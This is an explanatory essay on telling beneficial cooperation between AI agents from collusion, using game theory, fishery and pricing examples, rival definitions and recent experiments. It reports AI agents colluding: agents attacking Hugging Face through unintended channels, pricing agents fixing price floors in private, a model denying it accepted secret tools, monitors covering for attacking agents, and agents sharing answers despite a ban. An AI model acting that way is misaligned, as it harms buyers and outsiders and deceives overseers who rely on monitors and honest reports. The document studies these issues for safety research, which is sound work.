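# Telling beneficial cooperation between AI agents apart from collusion against people

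## Why the same behaviour can be cooperation or collusion

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as writing software, negotiating a contract or setting prices in an online shop. It acts on behalf of a principal, the person or organisation whose goal it should serve. Agents that share a setting can often do better by dividing up work, sharing what they know, keeping agreements and returning favours. Cooperation in this sense means only that each agent does better, by its own goal, than if all had acted separately. It may benefit or harm outsiders, the people and organisations that the group's conduct affects but that are not part of the group. Cooperation that wrongs outsiders or the agents' own principals is called collusion, though economists, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about what makes it wrong.

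Human societies have the same problem. In *Bribery, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions* (carried by Naked Capitalism in 2017), Muthukrishna describes corruption as the flip side of cooperation. People readily help relatives, friends and those who return favours, but this can undermine the larger cooperation on which a modern state depends. For example, an official who gives a contract to his cousin is cooperating with the cousin in a way that can harm the public.

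In practice, people watching AI agents need to tell beneficial cooperation from collusion. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows why this is difficult.

### One round, then many

Two agents, A and B, each choose between holding back and going all out. The table shows their earnings, with A's listed first. "Earnings" here means whatever counts as success for each agent's goal.

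| | B holds back | B goes all out |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| A goes all out | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A earns 4 by holding back too and 6 by going all out. If B goes all out, A earns 0 by holding back and 2 by going all out. Either way, A earns 2 more by going all out, and the same is true for B. So both go all out and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 4 each if both had held back.

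In a social dilemma, each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse when all act selfishly. The table shows one example, the Prisoner's Dilemma. The outcome where both agents get 2 is a Nash equilibrium, which means that no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. The outcome where both get 4 is not a Nash equilibrium, because either agent could get 6 instead if it alone acted selfishly.

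That changes when the same two agents meet again and again. Let each agent hold back as long as the other has always done so, and go all out forever after the first breach (economists call this rule the "grim trigger"). Whether the threat works depends on how much the future matters. Let *w* be the weight an agent puts on the next round compared with the present one. It is a number between 0 and 1, and it falls if the agent is impatient or if the game may end before another round takes place. Holding back forever is then worth

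4 + 4*w* + 4*w*² + … = 4/(1 − *w*).

An agent that breaks ranks today earns 6 once and 2 in every later round, which is worth

6 + 2*w* + 2*w*² + … = 6 + 2*w*/(1 − *w*).

Holding back pays at least as well when 4/(1 − *w*) ≥ 6 + 2*w*/(1 − *w*). Multiplying through by (1 − *w*) gives 4 ≥ 6 − 4*w*, and so

*w* ≥ (6 − 4)/(6 − 2) = 0.5.

The top of the fraction is the immediate gain from a breach. The bottom is the difference between the breacher's payoff in its best round and its payoff in a round of the punishment that follows. At a weight of exactly 0.5, the agent is indifferent, because the breach gains 2 at once and the later losses of 2 a round, once weighted, also add up to 2. At 0.9, the later losses add up to 18, so the agent loses far more than it gains by breaching.

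The threat has to be believable, and it is here because once both agents go all out, neither gains by being the only one to stop. Repetition makes lasting cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because two agents that always go all out are also in equilibrium. If both know which round is the last, neither holds back in any round. Nobody can punish a breach in the final round, so both go all out there, which removes the reason to hold back in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

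Each agent must also be able to see what the other did. If a breach is detected one round late, the breacher collects 6 twice before the punishment starts, and the required weight rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. Cooperation is therefore easier to sustain when agents see each other's moves quickly and accurately. They can keep the arrangement going without messages, by watching and responding to each other's moves. When the result wrongs outsiders, this is called tacit collusion.

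Patience, memory and the ability to read a partner's behaviour all help agents to cooperate. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* lists how an agent discounts future rewards among the properties that should help predict how interactions between agents turn out. It explicitly does not rate any property as desirable or undesirable, because that depends on the agent's other properties and on where the agent is deployed.

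### A bay and a market

In the first story, A and B manage the fleets of two fishing companies that share a bay. A coastal town also lives off the bay, through its harbour, cannery and summer visitors. Holding back means a small catch, and going all out means filling the nets. When both hold back, the fish stock survives and the town's gain rises from 1 to 5.

In the second story, A and B set prices for the only two shops that sell some product. Holding back means keeping the price high, and going all out means undercutting the other shop. When both hold back, consumers pay higher prices, so the shops earn more on every sale and the consumers' gain falls from 10 to 3.

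| | Each agent earns | Town's gain (fishery) | Consumers' gain (market) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go all out | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Both hold back | 4 | 5 | 3 |

In both stories, the agents make the same moves, have the same earnings, and face the same temptation, punishment and threshold of 0.5. In both places, they punish whoever breaks ranks and earn twice what they would earn if they acted separately. A test for collusion that uses only a complete record of the agents' moves and earnings must therefore give the same verdict on the bay and the market, and one of those verdicts will be wrong. More data of the same kind or a cleverer statistic will not help.

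A blanket policy doesn't solve the problem either. If agents are never allowed to hold back together, the town drops from 5 to 1 and the fishing companies lose too. Allowing it everywhere reduces consumers from 10 to 3.

The argument above applies only to tests that look at payoffs alone. Real agents leave other traces, and a test that also reads their messages has more evidence to use. But some messages would not settle whether the agents are cooperating or colluding. "Let us both hold back this season" makes equally good sense in the bay and in the market, so it proves there was an agreement but does not show whether the agreement hurt anyone.

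The analyst also needs to know who else the conduct affects. This is easy to determine in an example with one town or one set of consumers, but much harder in real cases. Restaurants that buy fish from the bay are also outsiders, and they may well pay more in a season of small catches. If the analyst counts only the restaurants and only this season, the fishery begins to look like a cartel.

The other is the baseline against which to compare the outcome. The tables above use the case in which both agents go all out, and on that baseline consumers lose 7. But suppose a lasting price war would bankrupt one shop and leave the other with a monopoly under which consumers gain only 2. Compared with that, the 3 they get when both shops hold back is an improvement. Sellers accused of fixing prices have an obvious motive to make this argument, but it can still be true. Someone has to justify the choice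 of baseline, because the record of moves and earnings does not contain it.

Adding up everyone's gains and losses does not remove the need for judgement either. In the market, the two agents gain 4 between them and consumers lose 7, so the total falls from 14 to 11. Had consumers lost only 3, the total would have risen by 1, but consumers would still have been worse off. Whether that would count as collusion depends on whether the wrong lies in harming outsiders or in reducing the total, and the rival definitions disagree on this.

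The example of the bay and the market establishes only a point of logic. The argument needs just two settings with matching payoffs, so it doesn't depend on how models play such games. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns that toy games are poor evidence about how advanced agents will behave in the real world. The Prisoner's Dilemma is probably in language models' training data, and models respond to the wording of the story as well as to its payoffs. They may also detect that they are being tested. A model that holds back in such a game may simply be bad at pursuing its own goal.

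### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, provides the most widely used classification of how groups of AI agents can fail. It sorts failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate or compete, and by how far the agents' goals overlap.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal. Hammond and colleagues illustrate it with two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, that shared the goal of making way for emergency vehicles in simulated traffic. One copy was trained on the American rule of pulling over to the right and the other on a rule from India of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

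They use "conflict" to mean failed cooperation among agents whose goals differ but overlap. The term covers any outcome that could have been better for at least one agent without being worse for another, such as a war, a lawsuit or an overfished lake. Their example is a 2024 test by Piatti and colleagues in which language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limited capacity to absorb pollution. The best of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases.

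Collusion is cooperation where people do not want it, as in markets. The survey counts the spread of pricing algorithms at German petrol stations as an example because profit margins rose after stations adopted them. It also applies the term outside markets. Several methods for keeping AI safe rely on one system checking another, and they fail if the two work together. Such collusion wrongs the agents' own principal.

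Under this scheme, the same behaviour is good in one story and bad in the other. When both agents go all out, the result is conflict in the bay but healthy competition in the market. When both hold back, the result is a success in the bay but collusion in the market. An agent that learned to do well in Piatti's lake would have learned restraint, attention to what others take and perhaps a readiness to punish greed. Those skills could also help a petrol station get its neighbour to stop cutting prices.

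The scheme is useful because it separates failures to cooperate from unwanted cooperation, and measuring only one would miss the other. But it doesn't provide a way to decide whether cooperation is wanted, because Hammond and colleagues take the system's intended behaviour as given. That is reasonable for a retail market, where competition law has long provided a standard. When a mixed group of agents shares a code base, a power grid or a trading venue, it may be unclear whose intention counts.

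They also predict that miscoordination will shrink as agents get better at communicating and at modelling one another. They don't expect the same of conflict and collusion, because these problems come from the agents' goals, and more capable agents may produce worse outcomes.

### Large teams and rival agents

In February 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* described most of these dynamics as not yet having emerged. That description seemed less accurate the following year, at least for frontier AI systems.

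*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents at the AI company Anthropic, one lead and 999 helpers, that wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The first such proof, in September 2026, took dozens of agents and a human researcher 11 days. The larger team had some advantage because it started with 47 lemmas proved in the earlier work, but nobody steered it. Its agents claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work in a common database. Early attempts at the September proof had failed because of miscoordination, as agents lost track of the project and stopped working together. A company in this position has strong reason to make its agents better at cooperating.

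Agents of different principals have also begun to deal with each other. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents for 69 employees bargained over the employees' belongings for a week without human intervention. In the run whose deals were honoured, they struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then exchanged the goods. In parallel runs, employees represented by a weaker model got worse prices but rated their deals just as fair. The agents were bargaining, not colluding, but the result suggests that people who lose out through agents' dealings may not notice, so complaints are an unreliable way to detect such losses.

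Commerce is moving the same way. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes agents that already negotiate supplier contracts, and PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026) covers a service that lets agents transact with each other.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026 for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government. They found that few organisations deliberately connect their agents to one another. The main exception was coding tools that hand out subtasks to worker agents. They worry about what happens when agents from different organisations begin to interact. An organisation that runs every agent in a system can set the rules for all of them, but organisations that share a platform have to agree on rules with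 one another. On the open internet there may be no common authority at all, which leaves it unclear who should decide whether cooperation between agents is wanted.

Agents can collude even when they all work for a single principal. In 2026, OpenAI agents coordinated through unintended channels to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson counts this as collusion because the agents should have worked independently. He warns that collusion is not the only danger, since training agents to be more cooperative, more competitive or harder to exploit creates different hazards in each case.

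Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports examples of both cooperation and collusion. In one experiment, 45 agents used a shared forum to look for flaws in open-source software and review each other's findings. In another, agents that set prices for competing sellers got a private channel and used it to agree on price floors.

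## What turns cooperation into collusion

The pricing agents in Anthropic's experiment talked in private and agreed on price floors. Buyers stood to pay more and hadn't been consulted, and human sellers who did the same would be breaking the law in most countries. Researchers have used each of these features to define collusion. Hammond and colleagues note that there is no universal definition. The word usually refers to secretive cooperation that harms somebody else, and the classic examples also break a law, a rule or an ethical standard. In an ordinary cartel all these features occur together, so the choice of definition hardly matters, but AI agents often show some of them without the others.

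### Secrecy

Merriam-Webster defines *collusion* as "secret agreement or cooperation especially for an illegal or deceitful purpose". The word "especially" makes the bad purpose optional, so this definition distinguishes collusion from other cooperation by its secrecy.

There is a good case for treating secrecy as a sign of collusion. Agents that are cheating have a reason to hide their messages, while agents working together on a large coding task do not. An observer can also look for hidden coordination without working out what prices or fish catches ought to be. As long as people can switch agents off, agents that plan something against people's wishes have to conceal it, so a search for secret coordination should find the most dangerous kinds.

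Secrecy doesn't reliably distinguish collusion from other cooperation. Friends who plan a surprise party agree in secret, but few people would accuse them of collusion unless the guest hated parties. Two shops that agree on a minimum price could post it on their front doors, and customers would pay just as much as if the shops had hidden it. The evaluator METR, which investigated the attack on Hugging Face, found that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to evade people, yet almost everyone who discusses the case calls it collusion.

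Concealment is an inconsistent sign of unfair dealing in experiments too. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered frontier models private tools in a card game and later asked those that accepted whether they had done so. When the observer could see only the model's own report, Claude Sonnet 5 always denied accepting the private tools. It also usually denied accepting tools that were open to every player. Claude Opus 5 accepted the private tools and never denied it. Two OpenAI models fit the secrecy definition better, since they sometimes hid the private tools and never hid the tools open to everyone.

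### Agreement and intention

In another tradition, collusion requires two or more parties to agree, or at least intend, to act together for their joint benefit. Competition law relies heavily on the idea of agreement.

*Coordination, Good and Bad* (2020) explains why a lawmaker might want such a definition with the example of a product that colluding sellers might price anywhere between $8 and $13, depending on costs that outsiders cannot easily see. Someone who sees it on sale for $8.75 cannot tell from the price whether the seller has done anything wrong. A law against charging more than $8 would punish sellers whose costs are high. Lawmakers could instead ban coordination, which doesn't require them to set a maximum price. If the ban works, buyers pay $8.75 when costs require it and less when they do not.

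However, agreement alone is far too broad a definition of collusion. The two fishing companies may sign a contract to limit their catch, and agents that divide up a coding task also have an agreement. People who favour this definition mean an agreement between parties who ought to act independently, which requires a separate standard for when parties ought to be independent.

Agents can also discuss colluding but then not take the collusive actions. *Colosseum* (2026), a system for auditing groups of language-model agents, calls this "collusion on paper" and found it was common among the Kimi-K2 models. A definition based on agreement would count it as collusion, although nobody loses anything.

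Harm that involves no agreement is the more serious problem. Hammond and colleagues point out that it is hard to attribute intent to a simple trading algorithm. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* analyses two sellers that choose pricing algorithms one after the other. The first adopts a method with a "no-regret" guarantee, meaning that in the long run it earns about as much as the best fixed price would have in hindsight. The second then looks for a profitable way to price against it. Prices end up near the monopoly level, even if the second seller can use only methods that do not react to its rival and so cannot carry a threat. Neither seller has promised or threatened anything, and both might truthfully say they were only trying to make money.

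Hammond and colleagues observe that two agents' decisions can become correlated through a common cause as well as through messages. For example, two shops that run copies of the same model may arrive at the same price because the copies reason in the same way. The ordinary meaning of "agree" can't settle whether they have agreed on anything.

### Harm to outsiders

A cartel's customers care about the price, however the sellers arrived at it. *The Invisible Handshake* (2025), a paper on trading algorithms, accordingly defines collusion by its result. Under this definition, algorithms collude when they coordinate, explicitly or tacitly, on strategies that keep prices distorted and benefit them at the expense of other market participants or society.

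Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023) had already expressed this idea mathematically in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*. Collusion is commonly understood to combine a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and mutual benefit at the expense of others. They kept only the third element. They left out secrecy because an open arrangement does the same harm, and intention because they did not want to assume that artificial systems intend anything.

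Their setting is a partially observable stochastic game. Several agents act over many rounds, each sees only part of the situation, and chance plays a role. A joint policy is a full description of how every agent behaves in every situation it might meet. Let *U*ᵢ(*P*) be the total reward that agent *i* can expect under joint policy *P*, where later rewards count for less, as in the repeated game of the previous section. Now choose a group of at least two colluders and a group of at least one victim, with no agent in both. A joint policy *Q* is weakly collusive relative to a baseline *P* if

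*U*ⱼ(*Q*) > *U*ⱼ(*P*) for every colluder *j*, and *U*ᵢ(*Q*) < *U*ᵢ(*P*) for every victim *i*.

It is strongly collusive relative to *P* if, in addition, both *P* and *Q* are Nash equilibria.

The definition covers only agents inside the game. To apply it to the bay and the market, we have to treat the town and the consumers as players who can gain or lose but have no moves. In the market, let *P* be constant undercutting and let *Q* be a high price that each shop maintains under threat of a lasting price war. If the weight on the next round is 0.9, moving from *P* to *Q* raises each shop's expected total from 20 to 40 and lowers the consumers' total from 100 to 30. The high price is therefore weakly collusive. It is also strongly collusive, because constant undercutting is an equilibrium and so is the high price whenever the weight is at least 0.5. Below 0.5, the high price would be only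 weakly collusive. Consumers would lose just as much while it lasted, but each shop would gain by undercutting, so it would probably not last.

In the bay, the fleets gain exactly what the shops gain, but the town's gain per round rises from 1 to 5. Nobody loses, so the fleets' restraint is not collusion even in the weak sense. With this definition, we can distinguish two cases that would look identical in any record of the agents' own moves and earnings, and we don't have to guess what the agents were thinking.

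### How the verdict depends on the baseline

Holding back in the bay counted as beneficial cooperation because the town was the only outsider. Now suppose there is also a fish wholesaler, who earns 6 a season when catches are large and 3 when they are small. If both fleets hold back, they gain and the wholesaler loses, so the definition counts conservation as collusion against the wholesaler. The town's gain makes no difference, because the definition requires only that the chosen victims lose. Almost every useful agreement leaves somebody worse off, so an analyst who looks hard enough can usually find a victim and classify the agreement as collusion.

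The verdict on the market example can also change if the baseline is the ruinous price war from the previous section. That war leaves consumers with only 2, and we assume the surviving monopolist would earn 7. Compared with this outcome, the high price is better for consumers and worse for the shop that would have won.

| Conduct | Baseline | Change for the two agents | Change for the outsider | Weakly collusive? |
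|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shops keep prices high | Both undercut forever | 2 to 4 each | Consumers: 10 to 3 | Yes |
| Shops keep prices high | Price war, then monopoly | 0 to 4 and 7 to 4 | Consumers: 2 to 3 | No |
| Fleets limit their catch | Both go all out | 2 to 4 each | Town: 1 to 5 | No |
| Fleets limit their catch | Both go all out | 2 to 4 each | Wholesaler: 6 to 3 | Yes |

Even the wholesaler's loss depends on how far ahead the analyst looks. Suppose large catches bring it 6 in the first season but only 1 in every later season, as the stock runs down and fish becomes more expensive, while small catches bring a steady 3. With *w* again as the weight on the next season, large catches are worth 6 + *w*/(1 − *w*) to the wholesaler and small ones 3/(1 − *w*). Small catches are worth at least as much when *w* ≥ 0.6, so conservation is strongly collusive against the wholesaler at a weight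 of 0.55 but has no victim at 0.9.

Requiring the baseline to be an equilibrium helps a little, because it rules out comparing the shops' prices with prices so low that either shop would gain by raising its own. But repeated games tend to have many equilibria. In this market, both the price war and the cartel price are equilibria, so an analyst cannot use the requirement to decide which of them consumers should have had.

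Real experiments run into the same difficulty. Zeng and Rudzicz applied the weak definition to language models, but did not attempt the strong one because such models need not play equilibria. The weak definition fitted well in their card game. The two colluders scored far higher than in a run without the private tools, and the other players scored lower. It fitted less clearly in their other game, *Cleanup*, where four agents collect apples that keep growing only if somebody cleans a river, and any agent can freeze a neighbour for five steps. After two agents gained a private channel, the other two agents' average score fell from 5.54 to 0.32, but the colluders' average also went from 6.79 to 5.87, a change that could be due to chance. When the colluders had a private strategy hint instead of a channel, the other two agents' average fell from 6.19 to 0.06, while the colluders' average stayed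 about the same.

The colluders did not gain compared with their own earlier games, so on that baseline their conduct does not meet the definition. Zeng and Rudzicz use a different but sensible baseline, a separate run in which nobody received a tool, and the colluders' cumulative score is higher than in that run. But two players lost nearly everything on either comparison, and it seems odd that meeting the definition should depend on whether the colluders profited.

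The harm definition can also count agents as colluders when they have done nothing. Suppose a third shop closes for unrelated reasons. The two remaining shops sell more without changing anything, and customers who lived near the third shop have to walk further. The two shops count as colluders because they gained and those customers lost. The definition can also cover ordinary competition, such as when two friends improve a business plan together and both gain by taking customers from a rival.

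### Communication followed by harm

Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, wanted a definition they could build a detector on, and they found the one by Foxabbott and colleagues unsuitable. That definition requires a known utility for every agent, which is a number for how good the agent considers each outcome. Language models' preferences may not be consistent enough to describe with such numbers. Rose and colleagues also do not think the agents' preferences matter. The Hugging Face attack damaged a company outside the group, but it left no agent worse off, and none was clearly better off except by the goals OpenAI had set.

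They also object to naming the victims in advance, because an agent can collude in one round and be a victim in the next. They think it is enough that somebody outside the group is worse off at the time. And they think the definition should require some form of communication, since agents that do not communicate are merely coordinating. The example of the two shops that profited when a third one closed is a good argument for this requirement.

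Under their replacement, a group of two or more agents colludes at a given time if it meets these conditions:

- Communication: all members have exchanged information with each other by then, whether directly, through other agents or by observing one another's past actions.
- Harmful action: the communication leads every member to take an action that benefits it, by the goal it was given, but harms other agents or outside parties. The operator of the platform decides which actions are harmful.
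- Causation: for each member there is some communication without which it would not have taken the harmful action.

This handles several of the difficult cases above. An open cartel counts as collusion, talk without action does not, and we can judge a case without knowing what a language model really wants.

In practice, though, Rose and colleagues drop the requirement of causation. To verify causation, an investigator would have to run the episode again with a message removed, which is often impossible outside a simulation. Their working definition requires only communication, harmful action and a correlation between the two. They mention a stronger alternative, Granger causality, which requires that earlier messages help to predict later harmful actions. Investigators could check this from the records, but it would not prove that the messages caused the actions.

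Dropping causation from the definition matters more than it may seem, because the definition then covers almost any two agents that do harm and can observe each other's actions. Suppose two shopping agents exchange delivery times every morning, and each decides on its own to mislead customers about a product. They are not colluding under the full definition, because they would have misled customers without the messages, but they may well be under the working version. Observing another agent's past actions also counts as communication, and every agent does this in a market with public prices.

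The labels still depend on a baseline, because an operator who labels a high price or a small catch as harmful must be comparing it with some other price or catch. The operator now makes that comparison while writing the labels, so readers of the results are less likely to notice it.

### Breach of a rule or role

One way to decide what should have happened is to use a rule that somebody has already written down. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) reports a common definition of collusion as a coordinated deviation from prescribed rules or norms that gains the participants an advantage at the expense of others. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) defines it as secret coordination that departs from the designer's intended rules, undermines goals such as fairness or safety, and benefits the agents at others' expense. *Colosseum*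 uses the objective that a designer gave the whole group and examines how a coalition within the group pulls the result away from it.

Under a closely related definition, an agent colludes if its dealings with other agents lead it to abandon its assigned role. Dictionary.com's entry for *collusion* includes an old legal sense, in which the parties "appear as adversaries though in agreement". That sense fits an AI monitor that is meant to catch another agent's misbehaviour but lets it pass.

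This is probably the most practical definition for a developer who checks its own agents, because the rule exists before the agents act and can be given to them, and the developer doesn't have to estimate what prices or scores would have been without the conduct.

Rules can be bad, however. The dictionary's example is a husband and wife who collude to obtain a divorce. Where courts granted divorces only for misconduct, couples who both wanted a divorce sometimes staged misconduct. They broke the rules and deceived the court, but it is hard to say who was wronged, and many countries have since changed the law.

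Rules can also be missing. Hammond and colleagues warn that some AI collusion may currently be lawful because existing laws do not cover it. *More than Independent* (2026) tested the effect of removing a rule in swarms of agents. Some agents had an answer and could post it under a title, and others might find it if they thought of the same title. The original prompt forbade sharing answers. Even so, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-8B colluded in 73% and 62% of their opportunities to do so, respectively. The researchers then deleted the sentence containing the ban and tested 14 models in swarms of 16. Collusion rose in eight models, by 7 to 55 percentage points, fell in two and did not change in four.

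*More than Independent* calls the behaviour collusion in both conditions. If collusion means breaking a rule, that label is wrong for the runs without the ban. But agents that share answers may spoil a test of their individual ability even if nobody forbade sharing. It seems better to treat the designer's purpose as the standard in both conditions, and the ban in the prompt as an imperfect attempt to express it.

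### Cooperation that people do not want

The broadest definition of AI collusion is unwanted cooperation between AI systems, even if it is open and breaks no written rule. Hammond and colleagues use this definition, as does the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Collusion*, a call for research proposals, with the wording "undesired cooperation". Idowu and colleagues also open with it, then give the definition about breaking rules a paragraph later, although some cases count as collusion under only one of the two.

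The breadth of Hammond and colleagues' definition is useful because most definitions of collusion describe rivals, who are tempted to compete but would profit together if they resisted. Agents that share a single goal have no such temptation, but Hammond and colleagues want to count them as colluding too if together they do something that people do not want.

On a more sceptical view, this dislike is all there is to collusion. In the first example given for it, a monitor catches an agent hacking a data centre and alerts a human, who shuts the agent down. The monitor and the human gain and the agent loses, so by the definition of Foxabbott and colleagues the two have colluded against it, and the agent may well see it that way too, if it has a point of view. Similarly, firms that fix prices have solved a coordination problem from their own standpoint. An agreement among AI companies to slow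 down training for the sake of safety would have the same structure as a cartel's agreement to fix prices. Calling one cooperation and the other collusion requires a view on how dangerous AI is. The sceptic concludes that collusion has no distinctive structure that engineers could remove, and that developers who train agents to coordinate on large tasks should not be surprised when the agents coordinate on a bad one.

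One reply is that the dictionary is right and collusion is simply secret agreement. On this view, a monitor that quietly protects the agent is colluding against its principal, but a monitor that reports the agent and tells it so is not, because it hides nothing. The sceptic can answer with the surprise party and with the Hugging Face agents, which made little effort to hide. The reply also implies that a monitor that reports the agent is innocent only if it tells the agent, which a good monitor may have reason not to do.

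Another reply is that collusion depends on values but is not arbitrary, because it is cooperation against human values and so is exactly as well defined as they are. A more modest version defines collusion as cooperation that society disapproves of. This explains why friends who improve a business plan at a rival's expense are not colluding, since society regards the rival's loss as part of fair competition.

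The sceptic is right about structure, as the examples of the bay and the market showed, but someone's dislike isn't what turns cooperation into collusion. A landlord may dislike a tenants' association without having a legitimate complaint about it. Customers can also have a complaint about a cartel they never discover, and so never dislike.

### A party, a monitor and a union

Small cases make it easier to see what each definition is good for. The table includes two kinds of monitor because they differ only in whose side they take.

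| Case | Secret? | Agreed? | Who loses? | Breaks a rule or role? | Who objects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends plan a surprise party | Yes | Yes | Nobody, unless the guest hates it | No | Usually nobody |
| Monitor reports an agent's attack | Perhaps | Yes, with the principal | The attacking agent | No | The attacking agent |
| Monitor keeps quiet about the attack | Yes | Perhaps, with the agent | The principal | Yes | The principal |
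| Small clinics buy medicines as a pool | No | Yes | The suppliers | Depends on the law | The suppliers |
| Workers form a union and strike | No | Yes | The employer, perhaps its customers | Depends on the law | The employer |

The silent monitor is the only clear case of collusion in the table, and every definition can be made to fit it. Harm does not distinguish it from the monitor that reports, the clinics or the union, because somebody loses in each case. Definitions based on rules and roles work best, but under them, whether the clinics and the union are colluding depends on what lawmakers have decided, which has varied by country and period.

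Whether the report looks like collusion also depends on the baseline. It does when compared with an attack that nobody noticed, because the report makes the principal better off and the agent worse off, but not when compared with no attack at all, because the principal has gained nothing. Similarly, a union takes money from an employer if the baseline is the wage unorganised workers would accept. But if employers had been holding wages down together, the union may only be restoring what the workers would have earned in a competitive market.

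The word "collusion" does not always imply disapproval. *Appropriate collusion (organizing the weaker side)* (2017), a blog post, approves of the ban on price-fixing by powerful businesses, then asks whether the people who deal with those businesses should organise against them. It calls the buyers' organising "appropriate" collusion. Someone who used "collusion" only for conduct they condemned would still have to separate acceptable coordination from unacceptable, but would do so when deciding what to call collusion.

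### Joint action and entitlement

Much of the disagreement arises because people use the word "collusion" to cover two questions. One is whether the agents acted jointly. This is a question of fact, even if the evidence is poor and the answer is a matter of degree. Investigators can look for evidence in the agents' messages, or repeat the run without letting the agents communicate and compare the results. The other question is whether the outsiders were entitled to something better than they got, which data about the agents can't settle.

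Tests based on secrecy, agreement or communication are meant to answer the factual question, while tests based on harm, rules or dislike are meant to settle entitlement. So a test that used only agreement would count the fishery as collusion, and one that used only harm would count the wholesaler's ordinary bad luck as collusion. The wholesaler did lose out when the fleets held back, but it is much less clear that anybody owed it cheap fish from a stock that was running out. Similarly, the rival in the business-plan case had no right to weak competitors, and the hacking agent had no right to succeed. Dictionary.com's legal definition of collusion comes close to this idea of entitlement when it mentions defrauding "someone's rights".

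Separating these questions also shows why *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* is puzzling. Buyers paid close to the monopoly price, so anyone who thinks they were entitled to a competitive price will think they have a complaint. But it is unclear whether the sellers did anything together. If they did not, the remedy may be rules about which pricing algorithms are acceptable, rather than a search for conspirators.

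People can be entitled to have a price set independently without being entitled to a particular price. In the example from *Coordination, Good and Bad*, nobody can say whether buyers deserve to pay $8 or $8.75, but they can still be entitled to a price that the sellers set independently. This largely fixes the baseline in a market as the price independent sellers would have charged. It doesn't provide a baseline for the bay, where nobody is entitled to have the fleets act independently and most people would rather they did not. A society has to decide in which settings people are entitled to have others act independently, and AI agents are now entering many settings for which nobody has made that decision.

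### Who may judge

Most of these definitions rely on one party's judgment of the agents' behavior without discussing why that party should be the judge. Rose and colleagues let the platform's operator decide what counts as harm, and *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* refers to the designer's intentions. In their main test, Zeng and Rudzicz tell the agents that the tool is unfair to the other players, and they count refusal as the correct response throughout. This is not a problem in a laboratory game, because the researchers wrote the rules and no outsider has a competing claim to judge.

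Outside the laboratory, the operator may have a stake in whether the agents' cooperation counts as collusion. A marketplace that takes a percentage of every sale earns more per sale when sellers keep prices high, so it is a poor judge of whether buyers deserved lower ones. The agents' principals are also poor judges, since both shop owners may be delighted with what their agents have arranged. But giving every outsider who loses a veto would let the wholesaler block efforts to conserve the fish and let employers forbid unions.

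An appeal to human values works where people largely agree, as they do about theft. It gives little guidance in a dispute between an employer and a union, because the people on both sides have human values. A proposal that AI companies slow down together is even harder to judge. People who fear the technology see the slowdown as a safety measure, while people who depend on cheap access to it may see a cartel, and they disagree about the facts as well as about what matters.

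Public law is a better basis for deciding what counts as collusion than the judgment of any of the parties. It binds both sides and provides procedures for hearing them, and courts have long experience of telling cartels from unions. But it is slow, varies between countries, and does not yet cover much of what agents do. The law is hardly needed where a single organisation runs all the agents and nobody outside is affected.

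Researchers cannot settle what counts as collusion for everyone, but they can state whose losses they counted, which baseline they used, and whose judgement they relied on. Current figures for "collusion" measure different things. *More than Independent* counts shared answers even where no rule forbids sharing, *Colosseum* measures departures from a designer's objective, and Zeng and Rudzicz compare scores with those from a run without secret tools. A model could therefore do well on one measure and badly on another while behaving the same way.

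## Whether training agents to cooperate also teaches them to collude

Whichever definition of collusion developers adopt, they want agents that hold back in the bay and compete in the market. Research on cooperative AI has worked mostly on the bay. Researchers put agents into social dilemmas, see them fail, and look for training that helps. The worry is that the same training makes agents better at fixing prices, or at covering for each other in front of a monitor. It depends on four premises:

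1. Agents need certain abilities to cooperate in a social dilemma. They have to model one another, communicate, make commitments that others believe, and reward or punish.
2. The same abilities hold a cartel together.
3. Cooperation training rewards the agents in the game for doing well and usually leaves outsiders out of the reward.
4. Agents carry what they learn over to new settings.

If all this is true, an agent trained to succeed in the bay will have the skills to take part in a cartel in the market, and no reason to avoid harming customers.

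### The worry since 2020

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sets out a research agenda for the field and includes a section on the possible downsides of cooperation. Better cooperation can hurt those left out of it and undermine competition that serves the public. Examples include students who share answers in an exam and peer reviewers who ask authors for payment. Cooperative skills also overlap with coercive ones, because an agent that can make a credible promise can make a credible threat. Developers cannot simply leave punishment out of the training, since much useful cooperation depends on it.

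They still proposed that large, widespread gains in cooperative skill tend to leave the world better off. The cooperators gain by definition, and the harm to others is a side effect that should often be smaller than that gain. Gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, as when both players in a chess match train harder. In biological and cultural evolution, larger cooperative structures also seem to have done better than small parasitic ones.

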